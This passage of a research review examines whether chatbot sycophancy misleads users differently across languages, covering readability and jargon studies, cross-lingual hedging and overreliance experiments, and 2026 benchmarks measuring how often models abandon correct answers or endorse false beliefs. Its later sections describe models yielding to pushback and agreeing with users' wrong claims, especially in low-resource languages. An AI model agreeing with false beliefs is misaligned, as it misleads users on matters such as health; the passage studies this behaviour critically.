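Scharrer led another study, published in 2017, that used real articles. Alex Fradera reports that its 73 German participants had an average age of 34 and a range of educational backgrounds. They agreed more with the claims in articles for the general public than with those in articles for experts. According to the Times Higher Education article *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, people who read the expert articles were less likely to make a firm recommendation without deferring to expert advice.

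The hard articles, then, made readers defer to other experts and believe the text itself less. If chatbot users react in the same way, a plain "it's basically a bad cold" is more dangerous than the version about pharmacological intervention, which might send more of them to a doctor. The participants were German, which suggests that texts can be hard enough to have this effect even in a language with many transparent words. Vocabulary was probably only part of the difficulty, since popular articles also tend to have simpler sentences and leave out detail.

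It is less clear that chatbot users would react this way. Someone reading a magazine article about medicine can easily think of a doctor as the expert and the article as something less, but someone typing symptoms into a chatbot may think of the chatbot as the expert. Deferring to the expert would then mean doing what the chatbot says, and *d* could be high. The easiness studies can't settle this, because they didn't include a source that was both the text and the adviser.

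### What a medical name adds

Medical names can change how people see an illness, which is different from making them trust the speaker. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, asked 52 Canadian undergraduates to rate sixteen conditions, giving each student either the medical or the everyday name. Eight had medical names that had recently become popular, such as "seborrheic dermatitis" for dandruff and "erectile dysfunction disorder" for impotence. The other eight had long had both kinds of name, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack".

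For the first eight conditions, the medical name made the condition seem more serious (4.95 against 3.77 on a ten-point scale) and more like a real disease (2.47 against 1.83 on a four-point scale). Students also thought the condition was rarer when it had its medical name, estimating that 68 in 1,000 people their age would have it within a year, against 122 for the everyday name. Giving students a description of the symptoms did not significantly change the effect of the name.

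Undergraduates found the everyday names of long-established conditions slightly more serious than the medical names, at 6.90 against 6.46. "Heart attack" apparently frightened them more than "myocardial infarction". So the medical name seems to matter most when people haven't yet made up their minds about the condition. Pneumonia is a long-established disease, so it is a poor candidate for the effect.

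Young and colleagues could not say which feature of the medical names caused the effect. It may not have been opacity, because "erectile dysfunction disorder" consists of English words that many adults know. The effect might also counteract false reassurance, by making an illness sound too grave to ignore. It would do more harm when users wrongly believe they are ill, for example when a model agrees with a healthy person that ordinary tiredness is a disease and gives it an impressive name.

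### Long words and clever authors

Many writers believe that long words impress people. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then ran five small experiments with other Stanford students to test whether this works.

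In the first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application to a graduate programme in English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to +7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

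Replacing words with a thesaurus can also make a text worse in other ways, so the next two experiments tried to rule out that explanation. Thirty-nine students each read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one rated the author as more intelligent. Another 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation abstract. This time Oppenheimer used the thesaurus to replace long words with shorter ones, and the author's intelligence rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. If mechanical replacement were the problem, it should have lowered the rating here too.

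These results are less solid than their fame suggests. The paper describes the main differences in the first two experiments as significant at the 0.05 level, but the test statistics it reports, F(2, 70) = 2.46 and F(1, 39) = 3.65, correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. Still, all the experiments found effects in the same direction, and in the first one complexity correlated significantly with rejection. Needless long words don't seem to have helped, and probably hurt a little.

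Oppenheimer's explanation is that people use ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a clue to a text's quality. Song and Schwarz (2010) review evidence that even the print font can affect judgements of truth and risk in this way. In Oppenheimer's fourth experiment, a hard-to-read font lowered ratings of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04.

The fifth experiment reversed the effect. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer low on toner, so that the 27 participants could see why it was hard to read. Those with the faint copy rated the author *more* intelligent than those with a clean one (5.0 against 4.0). They seem to have overcorrected for the bad print. By analogy, users who attribute an answer's difficulty to medicine itself might give the chatbot extra credit for it, though faint print is very different from hard words.

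### The guru effect

Some obscure authors have devoted readers, which is puzzling if difficulty usually counts against an author. The anthropologist Dan Sperber called this the guru effect. Readers faced with an obscure passage can conclude either that the author had no good reason to be obscure or that the thought was too deep for plain words. Those who already admire the author will tend to choose the second explanation. If they then treat the supposed depth as a further reason for admiration, they will read the next obscure passage even more charitably.

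Sperber saw no reason to think that people reading alone make this mistake systematically. In his account, the effect builds up in groups, where admirers reassure one another that the master is worth the effort. Someone alone asking a chatbot about a cough has no such group, although AI's general reputation might provide some of the same reassurance.

Martin, Summerville and Wickline tested the idea in *Persuasion and Pragmatics* (2017). Their second experiment found that when people had no strong feelings about a message, they viewed it more favourably if it came from a more credible source. The difficulty of the text had no significant effect, and Martin and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the guru effect. Oppenheimer's Descartes experiment is a second, rougher test. Half of the students were told that Descartes had written the passage, which should have made them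 ready to see depth in it. They still rated its author's intelligence at 6.5 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after the harder one, a gap of 0.9 points. The gap was 0.7 points among students who were not told who wrote it, so the famous name did not make difficulty an advantage.

Neither test involved a group of admirers or long acquaintance with the author, so both may have missed the conditions in which gurus thrive. Their results still count against the simpler idea that a trusted source gains authority just by being hard to follow.

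A trusted source can still give a label more weight. *Label matters* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read about a character with symptoms of depression. Calling the condition "depression" made them more convinced that the character had it only when they also learned that a doctor had made the diagnosis. With a female character, though, the effect of the label did not depend on the diagnosis. "Depression" is not a difficult word, so this is evidence about authority and labels more than about hard words.

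### When difficulty might help

Hard words are most likely to raise belief when they seem necessary. Oppenheimer studied needless complexity, and warned that a long word may well make a good impression when it is the best one for the job. The formal answer about pneumonia contains both necessary and needless hard words. "Pneumonia" is the ordinary English name for the illness, so using it should not make the answer less believable. "Does not warrant pharmacological intervention" could have been "doesn't need medicine", and readers who notice this may think less of the answer.

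Whether readers notice needless jargon depends on how well they know the subject. A nurse can tell which medical terms are necessary, and finds them all easy to read anyway. Oppenheimer suggested that experts might even mark a text down for lacking jargon, because they would suspect that the author was an outsider. A reader with no medical knowledge can't easily tell which words the subject requires, and may assume that it requires all of them. Stanford students are unusually good readers, so we can learn little from the experiments about people who give up halfway through a sentence. Corson was worried about those people, and they may be the most likely to rely on what they already think of the chatbot.

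### From words to languages

None of these experiments compared how persuasive technical words are in two languages, and none used answers from an AI model. The claim that false agreement is more convincing in English than in German is therefore an inference from the claim that hard words affect belief. The closest study to a direct comparison is a 1981 one by Hatano, Kuhara and Akiyama, which dalla Chiesa describes as an attempt to support Suzuki. It compared how Japanese undergraduates interpreted kanji compounds with how American students interpreted words built from Greek and Latin. This is evidence about whether readers can understand the words, but not about whether they believe or act on statements that use them.

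The easiness studies suggest, if anything, the opposite inference. German and Japanese readers can take more of the words apart, so they may overestimate their ability to judge a false answer, while English readers may be more inclined to ask someone else. This is a tentative guess, because it assumes that readers treat a chatbot like an article and that being able to take words apart makes a whole answer feel easy.

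German is a good language for testing this, because the same false answer can call the illness either *Lungenentzündung* or *Pneumonie*. Researchers could show each version to people who believe the illness is just a heavy cold, and record how many choose to see a doctor. The language, the country and the rest of the answer would stay the same. If fewer people chose to see a doctor after reading *Pneumonie*, there would be some reason to worry about languages that have only the opaque word.

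## Third view: certainty words mean different things in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) argue in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that how far people rely on an answer depends on how speakers of their language normally use and read epistemic markers, such as "I think" and "definitely". If a model wrongly agrees that pneumonia is just a heavy cold but adds "I think", the hedge may prompt an English reader to check the answer, while a Japanese reader may take it as ordinary politeness and rely on the answer anyway.

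### Hedging habits in five languages

Japanese is the clearest example of a language whose speakers hedge by default. They often end a statement with *to omou*, "(I) think that". Endo and Hotta (2024), in *Reanalyzing the "to omou" 'I think' Construction*, found 8,519 examples of this construction and its variants in 200 hours of everyday conversation. In about a thousand of them, the speaker softened the statement further by putting *kana* ("I wonder") just before the construction. Lauwereyns (2000), in *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse*, counts *omou* as a hedge, along with *tabun* ("probably") and *toka* ("or something").

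But *to omou* doesn't always express doubt. Yokomizo (1998) summarises the linguist Moriyama's distinction between facts and opinions. Adding *to omou* to a factual claim, such as that someone has arrived at the university, marks it as a personal belief that could be wrong. Adding it to an opinion, such as that Japan's medical system is flawed, makes the statement less forceful without suggesting any lack of conviction. The claim that pneumonia is just a heavy cold is a claim of fact, though a false one, so on Moriyama's account *to omou* should still signal some doubt there.

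The evidence on German is less clear than Rathi and colleagues suggest. They cite Kranich's *To hedge or not to hedge* (2011), among others, for the claim that German speakers use more strengtheners, such as "definitely". Kranich compared English and German popular science articles and found that English writers used words like "might" and "perhaps" much more often, while German writers tended to choose words for high probability, such as "probably". But "probably" is still a hedge, so this shows that German writers hedge less often and less heavily, not that they use more strengtheners. German translations of English articles fell between the two, because some English habits survived translation. A model that learned mostly from English text might also fall between the two when it writes in German.

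Rathi and colleagues also describe Mandarin as a language of strengtheners, but other evidence points the other way. Gai and Wang (2022), in *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles*, counted hedges and strengtheners in 150 economics papers. British and American authors used 198 hedges and 123 strengtheners per 10,000 words. Chinese authors writing in Chinese used 71 and 46, far fewer of both but in nearly the same proportion. The reasons for hedging may differ more than the proportions do. According to *We may conclude that*, a comparison of research article conclusions, Chinese authors hedge mainly to show politeness and humility, while English-language authors hedge more often to draw inferences or soften their results.

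Rathi and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that English and French speakers mostly use moderate phrases such as "I believe" and "I'm pretty sure". The evidence for all these habits ranges from chat among friends to economics papers, but none of it comes from conversations with AI models.

### What the models wrote

Rathi and colleagues tested whether models reproduce these habits. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions, each in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five with phrases of certainty and five with phrases of uncertainty, so that the models would add such phrases to their own answers. Crowdworkers in each language had supplied the phrases. The researchers asked each question with three different sets of samples,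 which produced 22,482 responses per model in each language.

Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers counted phrases rated 1 or 2 as hedges, 3 to 5 as moderate markers, and 6 or 7 as strengtheners. They trained classifiers on these ratings to sort the phrases from the Llama models.

In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues expected broadly this pattern from the linguistic research, although Gai and Wang's counts suggest that 80% is far too high for careful written Chinese.

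The Mandarin figure is also the least certain. The raters agreed least in Mandarin, and in general they disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong. The paper lists only three common Mandarin strengtheners, all built around 把握 (*bǎwò*), roughly "assurance". GPT-4o may simply have repeated one stock phrase.

The markers were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used a strengthener than when it didn't, and the Llama models were about equally accurate with every kind of marker. When GPT-4o used a strengthener, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its strengthened answers in English and 77% in German.

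### The same people in two languages

To find out how readers respond, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, English–French, English–German and English–Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question (for example, "What is the capital of Malawi?") came with the start of an AI model's response, such as "It is most likely". As in the study of African American English by Basoah and colleagues, participants never saw the answer itself. They chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later.

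In each language, five of the openings were hedges, fifteen were moderate, five were strengtheners, and five were plain, such as "The answer is". The same people answered in both languages, so any difference in their choices between the two can't come from comparing different people, though people may follow different cultural habits in each language.

The Japanese bilinguals relied more on hedges, moderate markers and strengtheners in Japanese than in English. The German bilinguals relied less on strengtheners in German than in English, but their reliance on hedges and moderate markers did not differ significantly between the two languages. The French bilinguals responded to markers in roughly the same way in both languages. The French and German groups both relied slightly less on plain answers in French or German than in English.

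### The overreliance calculation

Rathi and colleagues combined the two experiments in a measure they call overreliance risk. For answers with a strengthener, it is

overreliance risk = share of answers that users rely on × share of answers that are wrong.

In English, users relied on 66.34% of strengtheners and GPT-4o was wrong in 11.26% of its strengthened answers, so the risk is 0.6634 × 0.1126, or 7.47%. In Japanese, the rates were 78.91% and 14.85%, so the risk is 11.72%. Out of 100 strengthened answers, users would rely on about seven wrong ones in English and twelve in Japanese.

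| Language | GPT-4o responses with a marker | Reliance on strengtheners | Strengthened answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.2% | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 88.8% | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 54.8% | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 76.7% | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |
| Mandarin | 23.4% | not tested | 18% | not calculated |

The Japanese risk is nearly 1.6 times the English one, mainly because GPT-4o is wrong more often in Japanese. Readers' greater reliance on strengtheners accounts for less than half of the gap. With Japanese readers' reliance and GPT-4o's English error rate, the risk would be 8.9%. With English readers' reliance and its Japanese error rate, the risk would be 9.9%. The higher error rate in Japanese isn't specific to answers with strengtheners. GPT-4o got about 81% of all the exam questions right in English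 and 77% in Japanese, a gap of about four percentage points, and the gap for strengthened answers was just under four points.

The French figures show why the table's rows should be compared with caution. Reliance on French strengtheners was 12 points below the English figure, yet the French bilinguals treated markers much the same in both languages. The gap probably exists because the English figure is an average over all three groups, and the French bilinguals were more cautious than the others in English too. Some of the gap between 66% and 79% may also come from the kind of people who signed up for the Japanese version. Comparing each person's two sets of choices therefore gives better evidence for the third view than the table does.

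The formula also needs care when applied to false agreement. The 14.85% comes from exam errors, which are not sycophancy because no user was pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. It therefore doesn't measure *s*, the share of false beliefs that a model agrees with in Japanese. The reliance rate is closer to *r*, the share of false agreements that users act on, but the participants in this experiment had no earlier belief for the model to confirm.

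### Why more hedging did not protect Japanese readers

Rathi and colleagues argue that Japanese users are no safer than English users, even though GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, because readers of Japanese discount hedges. They attribute this to people interpreting a phrase according to how often speakers use it. If someone says "I think" before almost everything, listeners learn little from it about how sure that person is.

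Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers are each right 80% of the time. The first hedges 10% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 8 right and 8 wrong ones are hedged, so a hedged answer is only 50% likely to be right. The second adviser is more polite and hedges 55% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Now 44 right and 14 wrong answers are hedged, so a hedged answer is still 76% likely to be right. This is close to the adviser's overall 80%, so a listener can sensibly give the polite adviser's hedges little weight.

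The same reasoning could explain why reliance on strengtheners went up in Japanese and down in German. A speaker who says "definitely" stands out more, and seems to mean it more, where people usually hedge than where they often sound certain. The French result also fits if French and English speakers have similar habits.

A model's hedges don't necessarily carry the same information as a person's. Readers might apply what they know about polite Japanese speakers to a model that hedges for other reasons, or for none. They would then discount its hedges even if those hedges were good warnings. Less is lost with GPT-4o, because its markers were weak warnings in every language, but these readers would miss useful warnings from a better-calibrated model.

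The overreliance risk covers only answers with strengtheners, so we need to count all answers to see whether discounting can cancel the benefit of hedging. Suppose that 15% of both hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, and that English readers rely on 30% of hedged answers and 65% of the rest. If 5% of answers are hedged, users rely on 9.5 wrong answers in every 100. If a model hedges 60% of its answers and readers respond in the same way, the number falls to 6.6. But if readers of the more hedged language rely on 55% of hedged answers and 80% of the rest, the number is 9.8, so the extra hedging no longer reduces reliance on wrong answers. These reliance rates are invented. Rathi and colleagues showed that reliance shifts in the direction needed to cancel the extra hedging, but they didn't calculate whether the shift is large enough.

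A simpler explanation for the result on Japanese hedges is that readers may have relied on them more because they made stronger claims than the English hedges. The researchers grouped phrases by how certain they sounded to raters in each language, so a hedge in one language might not be a translation of a hedge in another. GPT-4o's most common English hedges were phrases like "It could be" and "It might be", while its most common Japanese ones included a bare *to omou*, "I think it is". Raters put the French and German equivalents, "je pense que c'est" and "ich denke, dass es ... ist", in the moderate group. If the reliance experiment drew on typical phrases from these lists, it compared "I think it is" in Japanese with "it might be" in English.

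This wouldn't explain why they also relied more on Japanese strengtheners and moderate markers. The politeness of *to omou* doesn't fully explain the result either, because trivia answers are factual claims, which Moriyama says *to omou* does weaken. An experiment could separate these explanations by using close translations and asking the same readers how sure each phrase sounds and whether they would act on it.

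### How well the result carries over to real use

The overreliance calculation multiplies error rates on exam questions by how often people chose to rely on a model for geography trivia. This assumes that people are as willing to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That held in the experiment because nobody could see the answers, but real users can reject an answer that looks absurd. The subject also matters, since people may accept a model's answer about the capital of Malawi but still call a doctor about a cough. The size of this difference may vary by language.

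Translation could have affected both experiments. People checked the machine-translated Japanese exam questions by hand, while the French, German and Mandarin ones came straight from Google Translate. A garbled question can produce a wrong answer regardless of the model's confidence, so translation may account for some of the higher error rates in those languages. The researchers also machine-translated the trivia, but clumsy wording seems more likely to reduce readers' reliance than to increase it, so it is a poor explanation for the extra reliance in Japanese.

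A bigger problem is that the models often didn't express certainty or doubt when told to. GPT-4o followed the format and produced a marker in only 29% of its English responses and 23% of its Mandarin ones, and the researchers excluded the rest. So although 80% of the Mandarin markers were strengtheners, only about 19% of all Mandarin responses had a strengthener.

In ordinary use, markers are rarer still. Rathi and colleagues note that models seldom express confidence unless asked, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research which similarly found that models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones. People relied on plain answers even more than on answers with strengtheners, so plain answers may be the most dangerous. The differences between languages also seem to change for plain answers. Reliance on them was slightly lower in French and German than in English,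 and the rise in Japanese was for answers with markers. If most false agreements are plain statements, how people read "I think" will have little effect on how many they believe.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models, released in 2024. Newer models make fewer errors on exam questions of this kind, which lowers the second number in the formula, and their share of hedges in each language may have changed too. How people read *to omou* probably changes much more slowly, so the reliance results should stay accurate for longer than the model figures.

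The reliance experiment left out Mandarin readers because the models produced too few Mandarin hedges to test. The best clue to how they might respond comes from *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013), a study of the probability words in reports by the UN's climate panel. The researchers asked students in London and Shandong, and then people in parks in London and Jinan, what percentage each word implied.

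The Chinese participants gave a median of 50% for the Chinese version of "likely", which the panel uses for probabilities above 66%. For "virtually certain", meaning above 99%, the medians were 86.5% among students and 80% in the park. British readers' estimates were also below the official ranges, but generally by less. If Mandarin readers interpret a chatbot's strengtheners the same way, they may rely on them less than English readers do, and the 80% figure would be less alarming. The official Chinese report also mistranslated "unlikely" with a word meaning "impossible", and half the students took it to mean a probability of zero.

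Doupnik and Richter found in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* that American and German-speaking accountants interpreted the uncertainty terms in international accounting standards differently. Professional training and official definitions evidently don't remove such differences.

### Newer work on expressed confidence

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the reliance experiment. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) ran the closest newer study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, which covers English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers at four levels of confidence and selected 80 per language. Native speakers then marked the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model's answer seemed to imply, on a scale from 0 to 100.

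The languages differed significantly at every level, most of all at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher values than the others did. Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values than speakers of any other language. Japanese speakers also disagreed more among themselves. The ranges people gave fell into two separate clusters for a quarter of the Japanese phrases, compared with about 14% of the English ones. One such phrase was a double hedge, "I can't assert it, but it may be A", which some Japanese readers took to mean almost no confidence and others a moderate amount.

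This supports the general claim that readers of different languages hear different amounts of confidence in an answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the Japanese result of Rathi and colleagues. If "definitely" stands out in a language where people usually hedge, Japanese readers should have given the most confident phrases higher values than English readers did, but they gave lower ones. They also didn't hear significantly more confidence in the least confident phrases. So a difference in how sure the phrases sounded probably doesn't explain the extra reliance in Japanese.

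Both studies could be right if readers sometimes rely on answers that sound unsure. A Japanese reader may notice that an answer sounds doubtful and still decide that it is good enough, perhaps because a modest adviser seems more trustworthy than a boastful one. Alternatively, GPT-5 mini may have written softer "high confidence" phrases in Japanese than in other languages, since the phrases were not translations of one another. The participants also differed, as Rathi and colleagues tested highly proficient bilinguals, while Terranova and colleagues asked only for a working knowledge of English.

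Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten usable raters per language, very few for claims about whole communities. They also excluded anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. They meant this to catch careless participants, but it could also have removed people who sincerely read the phrases unusually, so the true differences between languages may be larger. The rule removed three of the ten Hindi raters, two of the ten Mandarin raters and one of the ten Japanese raters, but nobody in the four European languages.

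The same study tested how well 23 versions of openly available models matched their confidence to their accuracy. They did best in English, significantly better than in every other language except French. *MlingConf* (2025) also found that estimates of a model's confidence worked best in English on general questions, but on questions about a particular culture they worked better in that culture's language. So a hedge in English is probably a somewhat better warning than a hedge in Japanese, even before accounting for how readers interpret it.

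The gap may be wider in languages with little training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested models on two benchmarks, covering 29 and 42 languages. Training models to follow instructions in well-resourced languages also made them more confident in poorly resourced ones, with little or no gain in accuracy. Rathi et al. and Terranova et al. studied only well-resourced languages, partly because their speakers are easier to recruit. There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether a chatbot's "I think" makes speakers of languages like Wolof or Sa'idi Arabic check its answer.

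## Fourth view: the model itself behaves differently in each language

A model may give users different answers depending on their language, whereas the first three views assume that users read the same false agreement and judge it differently. For example, if a user with a bad cough says it's just a heavy cold, the model could warn in English that pneumonia can be fatal but agree in Arabic. If it agrees with false beliefs twice as often in Arabic, it will mislead Arabic speakers twice as often, even if both groups judge wording in the same way.

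This explanation is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can put thousands of prompts to a model without recruiting participants. Several teams did so in 2026, and their results conflict. In some studies a model agrees least in English, while in others it gives way most in English.

### Not knowing and yielding

A model that agrees that pneumonia is a heavy cold may know better and give way to the user, or it may lack the knowledge in that language. Both failures add to *s*, the share of false beliefs that the model agrees with. Let *k* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly when nobody pushes it, *y* the share of those on which it yields to a false belief, and *g* the share of the remaining questions on which it ends up endorsing the false belief. Then

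*s* = *ky* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

In an invented example, two languages both have an *s* of 0.14. In the first, *k* is 0.9, *y* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. In the second, *k* is 0.8, *y* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5. Yielding causes most of the false agreement in the first language, and ignorance causes most of it in the second. Teaching the model to stand its ground would therefore help users less in the second language.

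Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, measured models' knowledge separately from their tendency to yield when challenged. They used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 100 from Global MMLU, a set of translated exam questions. They asked each question in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, using two small openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They then challenged every answer in four ways. The user called it incorrect, said that most people disagreed, expressed doubt, or said it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered.

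Pokharel and Agrawal called it "true sycophancy" when the model abandoned a right answer and "uninformed deference" when it abandoned a wrong one. The table gives their results on TruthfulQA for two of the models.

| Language | Qwen: right before any challenge | Qwen: right answers abandoned | GPT-5.4 mini: right before any challenge | GPT-5.4 mini: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
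| English | 70% | 64% | 79% | 26% |
| Spanish | 65% | 30% | 77% | 19% |
| French | 61% | 46% | 80% | 24% |
| Russian | 63% | 39% | 73% | 16% |
| Chinese | 63% | 22% | 77% | 20% |
| Japanese | 60% | 10% | 76% | 23% |

Qwen gave the most right answers in English, but it also yielded the most there. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of trials in which Qwen gave a right answer and kept it, which was only 25% in English against 54% in Japanese. A user who argued with Qwen was therefore better off doing so in Japanese, even though its first answers were less accurate in that language. Llama yielded most in Russian on both tests. GPT-5.4 mini yielded much less on average than the other two models, and its rates varied far less between languages than Qwen's did.

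A hundred questions is a small sample. The margins of error on yielding are mostly between four and seven percentage points, but Pokharel and Agrawal calculated them as if four challenges to the same question were four unrelated trials, so the true margins must be wider. Qwen's gap of 54 points between English and Japanese would easily exceed the wider margins, but GPT-5.4 mini's differences might not. GPT-5.4 mini's differences also changed with the test. On the exam questions, it yielded most in Japanese (30%) and least in Spanish (14%).

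The paper also gives an overall rate of changed answers, which is harder to interpret because it counts every change as a failure. Llama changed about 65% of its answers on TruthfulQA, but most of those had been wrong. Across the three models, 40–45% of the changes away from a wrong answer were to the right one. A model that dropped a wrong answer and picked another at random would do roughly as well, since it would be right half the time on a question with three options, like the paper's sample from TruthfulQA, and a third of the time on one with four, like its sample exam question. PARROT, a testing framework by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, avoids this scoring problem by counting self-correction separately from sycophantic agreement.

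The challenges also differ from the case of the user with the cough because none of them named a wrong answer, so the model had to find one itself. Pokharel and Agrawal accept that a suggested answer might produce a different pattern. The politeness of the challenges also varied by language. The Spanish ones address the model with the informal *tú*, while the French and Russian ones use the formal *vous* and *вы*. If models respond to a user's tone, this could explain some of the difference between languages.

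### Languages with little training data

All six of those languages have plenty of text for models to learn from. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 38 languages in three groups. Nineteen were high-resource languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and fourteen, including Hindi and Tamil, had less text available. The remaining five were Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are nearly absent from the data that companies use to teach models to follow instructions.

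Small models often produce garbled text in such languages, so the researchers didn't ask them to write anything. They prepared two fixed replies to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one declining to, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them. In one example, a user who eats only meat asks whether plants are mostly toxic. The agreeing reply begins with "Yes", while the other recommends a balanced diet. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a long reply is less probable than a short one simply because it has more of them. The researchers therefore scored each reply by its average log-probability per token:

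*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *x*, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the reply's *N* tokens. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher score. Six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters each went through 188,100 such comparisons on 33 topics.

| Model | High-resource languages | Languages with less text | Nearly absent languages | Rise from first column to last |
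|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

The rise was nearly as large for neutral topics as for safety-critical ones such as drug use and illegal activities. For Qwen, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives speakers of neglected languages no extra protection on the topics where they need it most.

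But a model that can't read the prompt would produce much the same pattern. With no basis for preferring either reply, it would choose the agreeing one about half the time, on dangerous and harmless topics alike. The rates in the nearly absent languages are close to half, ranging from 35% to 57%. Qwen's rise from 26.3% to 45.2% is what we would see if it chose at random on about 80% of the prompts in those languages and behaved normally on the rest. Random choice can't explain the three models above 50%, or the rates of over 70% that some models reached on dangerous topics, but a crude preference for certain wording might. In the published examples, the agreeing replies start with "Yes" and repeat much of the user's wording, and models tend to assign repeated words a high probability. To rule this out, the researchers could have scored the same two replies after a neutral question on the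 same topic, with no opinion from the user.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the rise to how text is split into tokens. A tokeniser trained on little Khmer breaks it into many tiny fragments, and they argue that a model then fails to connect those fragments with what it learned about disagreeing. In the general-purpose models, languages with more tokens per word had higher sycophancy rates. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, whose tokenisers handle Indian scripts efficiently, showed almost no rise in the middle group, which is mostly Indian languages.

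Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but it's a correlation that could also arise because companies that build a tokeniser for Indian scripts tend to train on more Indian text. The measure is also doubtful because it counts everything between two spaces as a word. Burmese, Khmer and Lao don't normally put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one very long word however good the tokeniser is. A further analysis found that language family and script predict sycophancy better than the amount of training data alone. However, it used 10 families and 18 scripts to explain 38 languages, and with that many categories the fit would have improved even if neither affected sycophancy.

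Translation may also explain some of the gap. The researchers used one of three translation systems, depending on the language. Two fluent annotators per language checked the translations and agreed with each other 90% of the time, but that figure measures their consistency, not how many translations they approved.

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They had simulated users state a wrong answer outright and counted how often three small models adopted it. The rates were 9 to 15 points higher on a multilingual version of an exam-question test than on the English one, and the gap in mathematics was 6 to 13 points. Because they selected questions on which models had already changed their answers to match a user's hint, the rates themselves (54–59% on the multilingual exam questions) overstate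 what ordinary users would see.

It seems fairly safe to say that small models are worse at contradicting users in languages they barely know. A Lao speaker asking about a cough gains nothing from learning whether the model agreed out of sycophancy or because it didn't understand the question. The developer does need to know, because a model that doesn't understand the question needs more Lao training text before it needs training to disagree with users.

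### Agreeing with a friend's opinion

The gaps between well-resourced languages are larger when the prompts concern contested opinions. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told each model that "one of my friends" held the opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and sorted the replies.

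GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of the opinions in Arabic (45%) and 63 in English (18%). Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash varied the most across languages, agreeing with 153 in French, 151 in Chinese, 126 in Arabic, 39 in English and only 7 in Portuguese. Aldahlawi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini agreed with 118 opinions in exactly one language, and that language was Arabic for 74 of them.

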